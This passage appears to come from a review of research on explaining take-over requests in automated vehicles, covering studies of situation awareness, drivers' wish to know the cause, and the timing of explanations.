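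A reason may also make people feel better informed without improving what they know. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) ran an online study with 225 people to test eight ways of presenting information. Participants rated the systems more highly than a version without the information, but their measured situation awareness was no better.

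Still, drivers seem to want the reason. Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud in real traffic, in a car that a hidden driver controlled. The need to understand the cause was one of five themes in their comments. These experts mostly kept watching the road, so they may have had more attention to spare for the question than a driver absorbed in a film.

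Both Körber and colleagues and Dixon and colleagues tested explanations given afterwards, but not as the last part of such a sequence. No experiment appears to have compared the whole sequence with other orders while measuring how well people drove. It is also unclear when the full account should be given. In Körber and colleagues' experiment it came after 14 seconds, when many drivers would still have been readjusting to the road. If stable control takes about 40 seconds, it might be better to give the account after a minute, or at the next red light.
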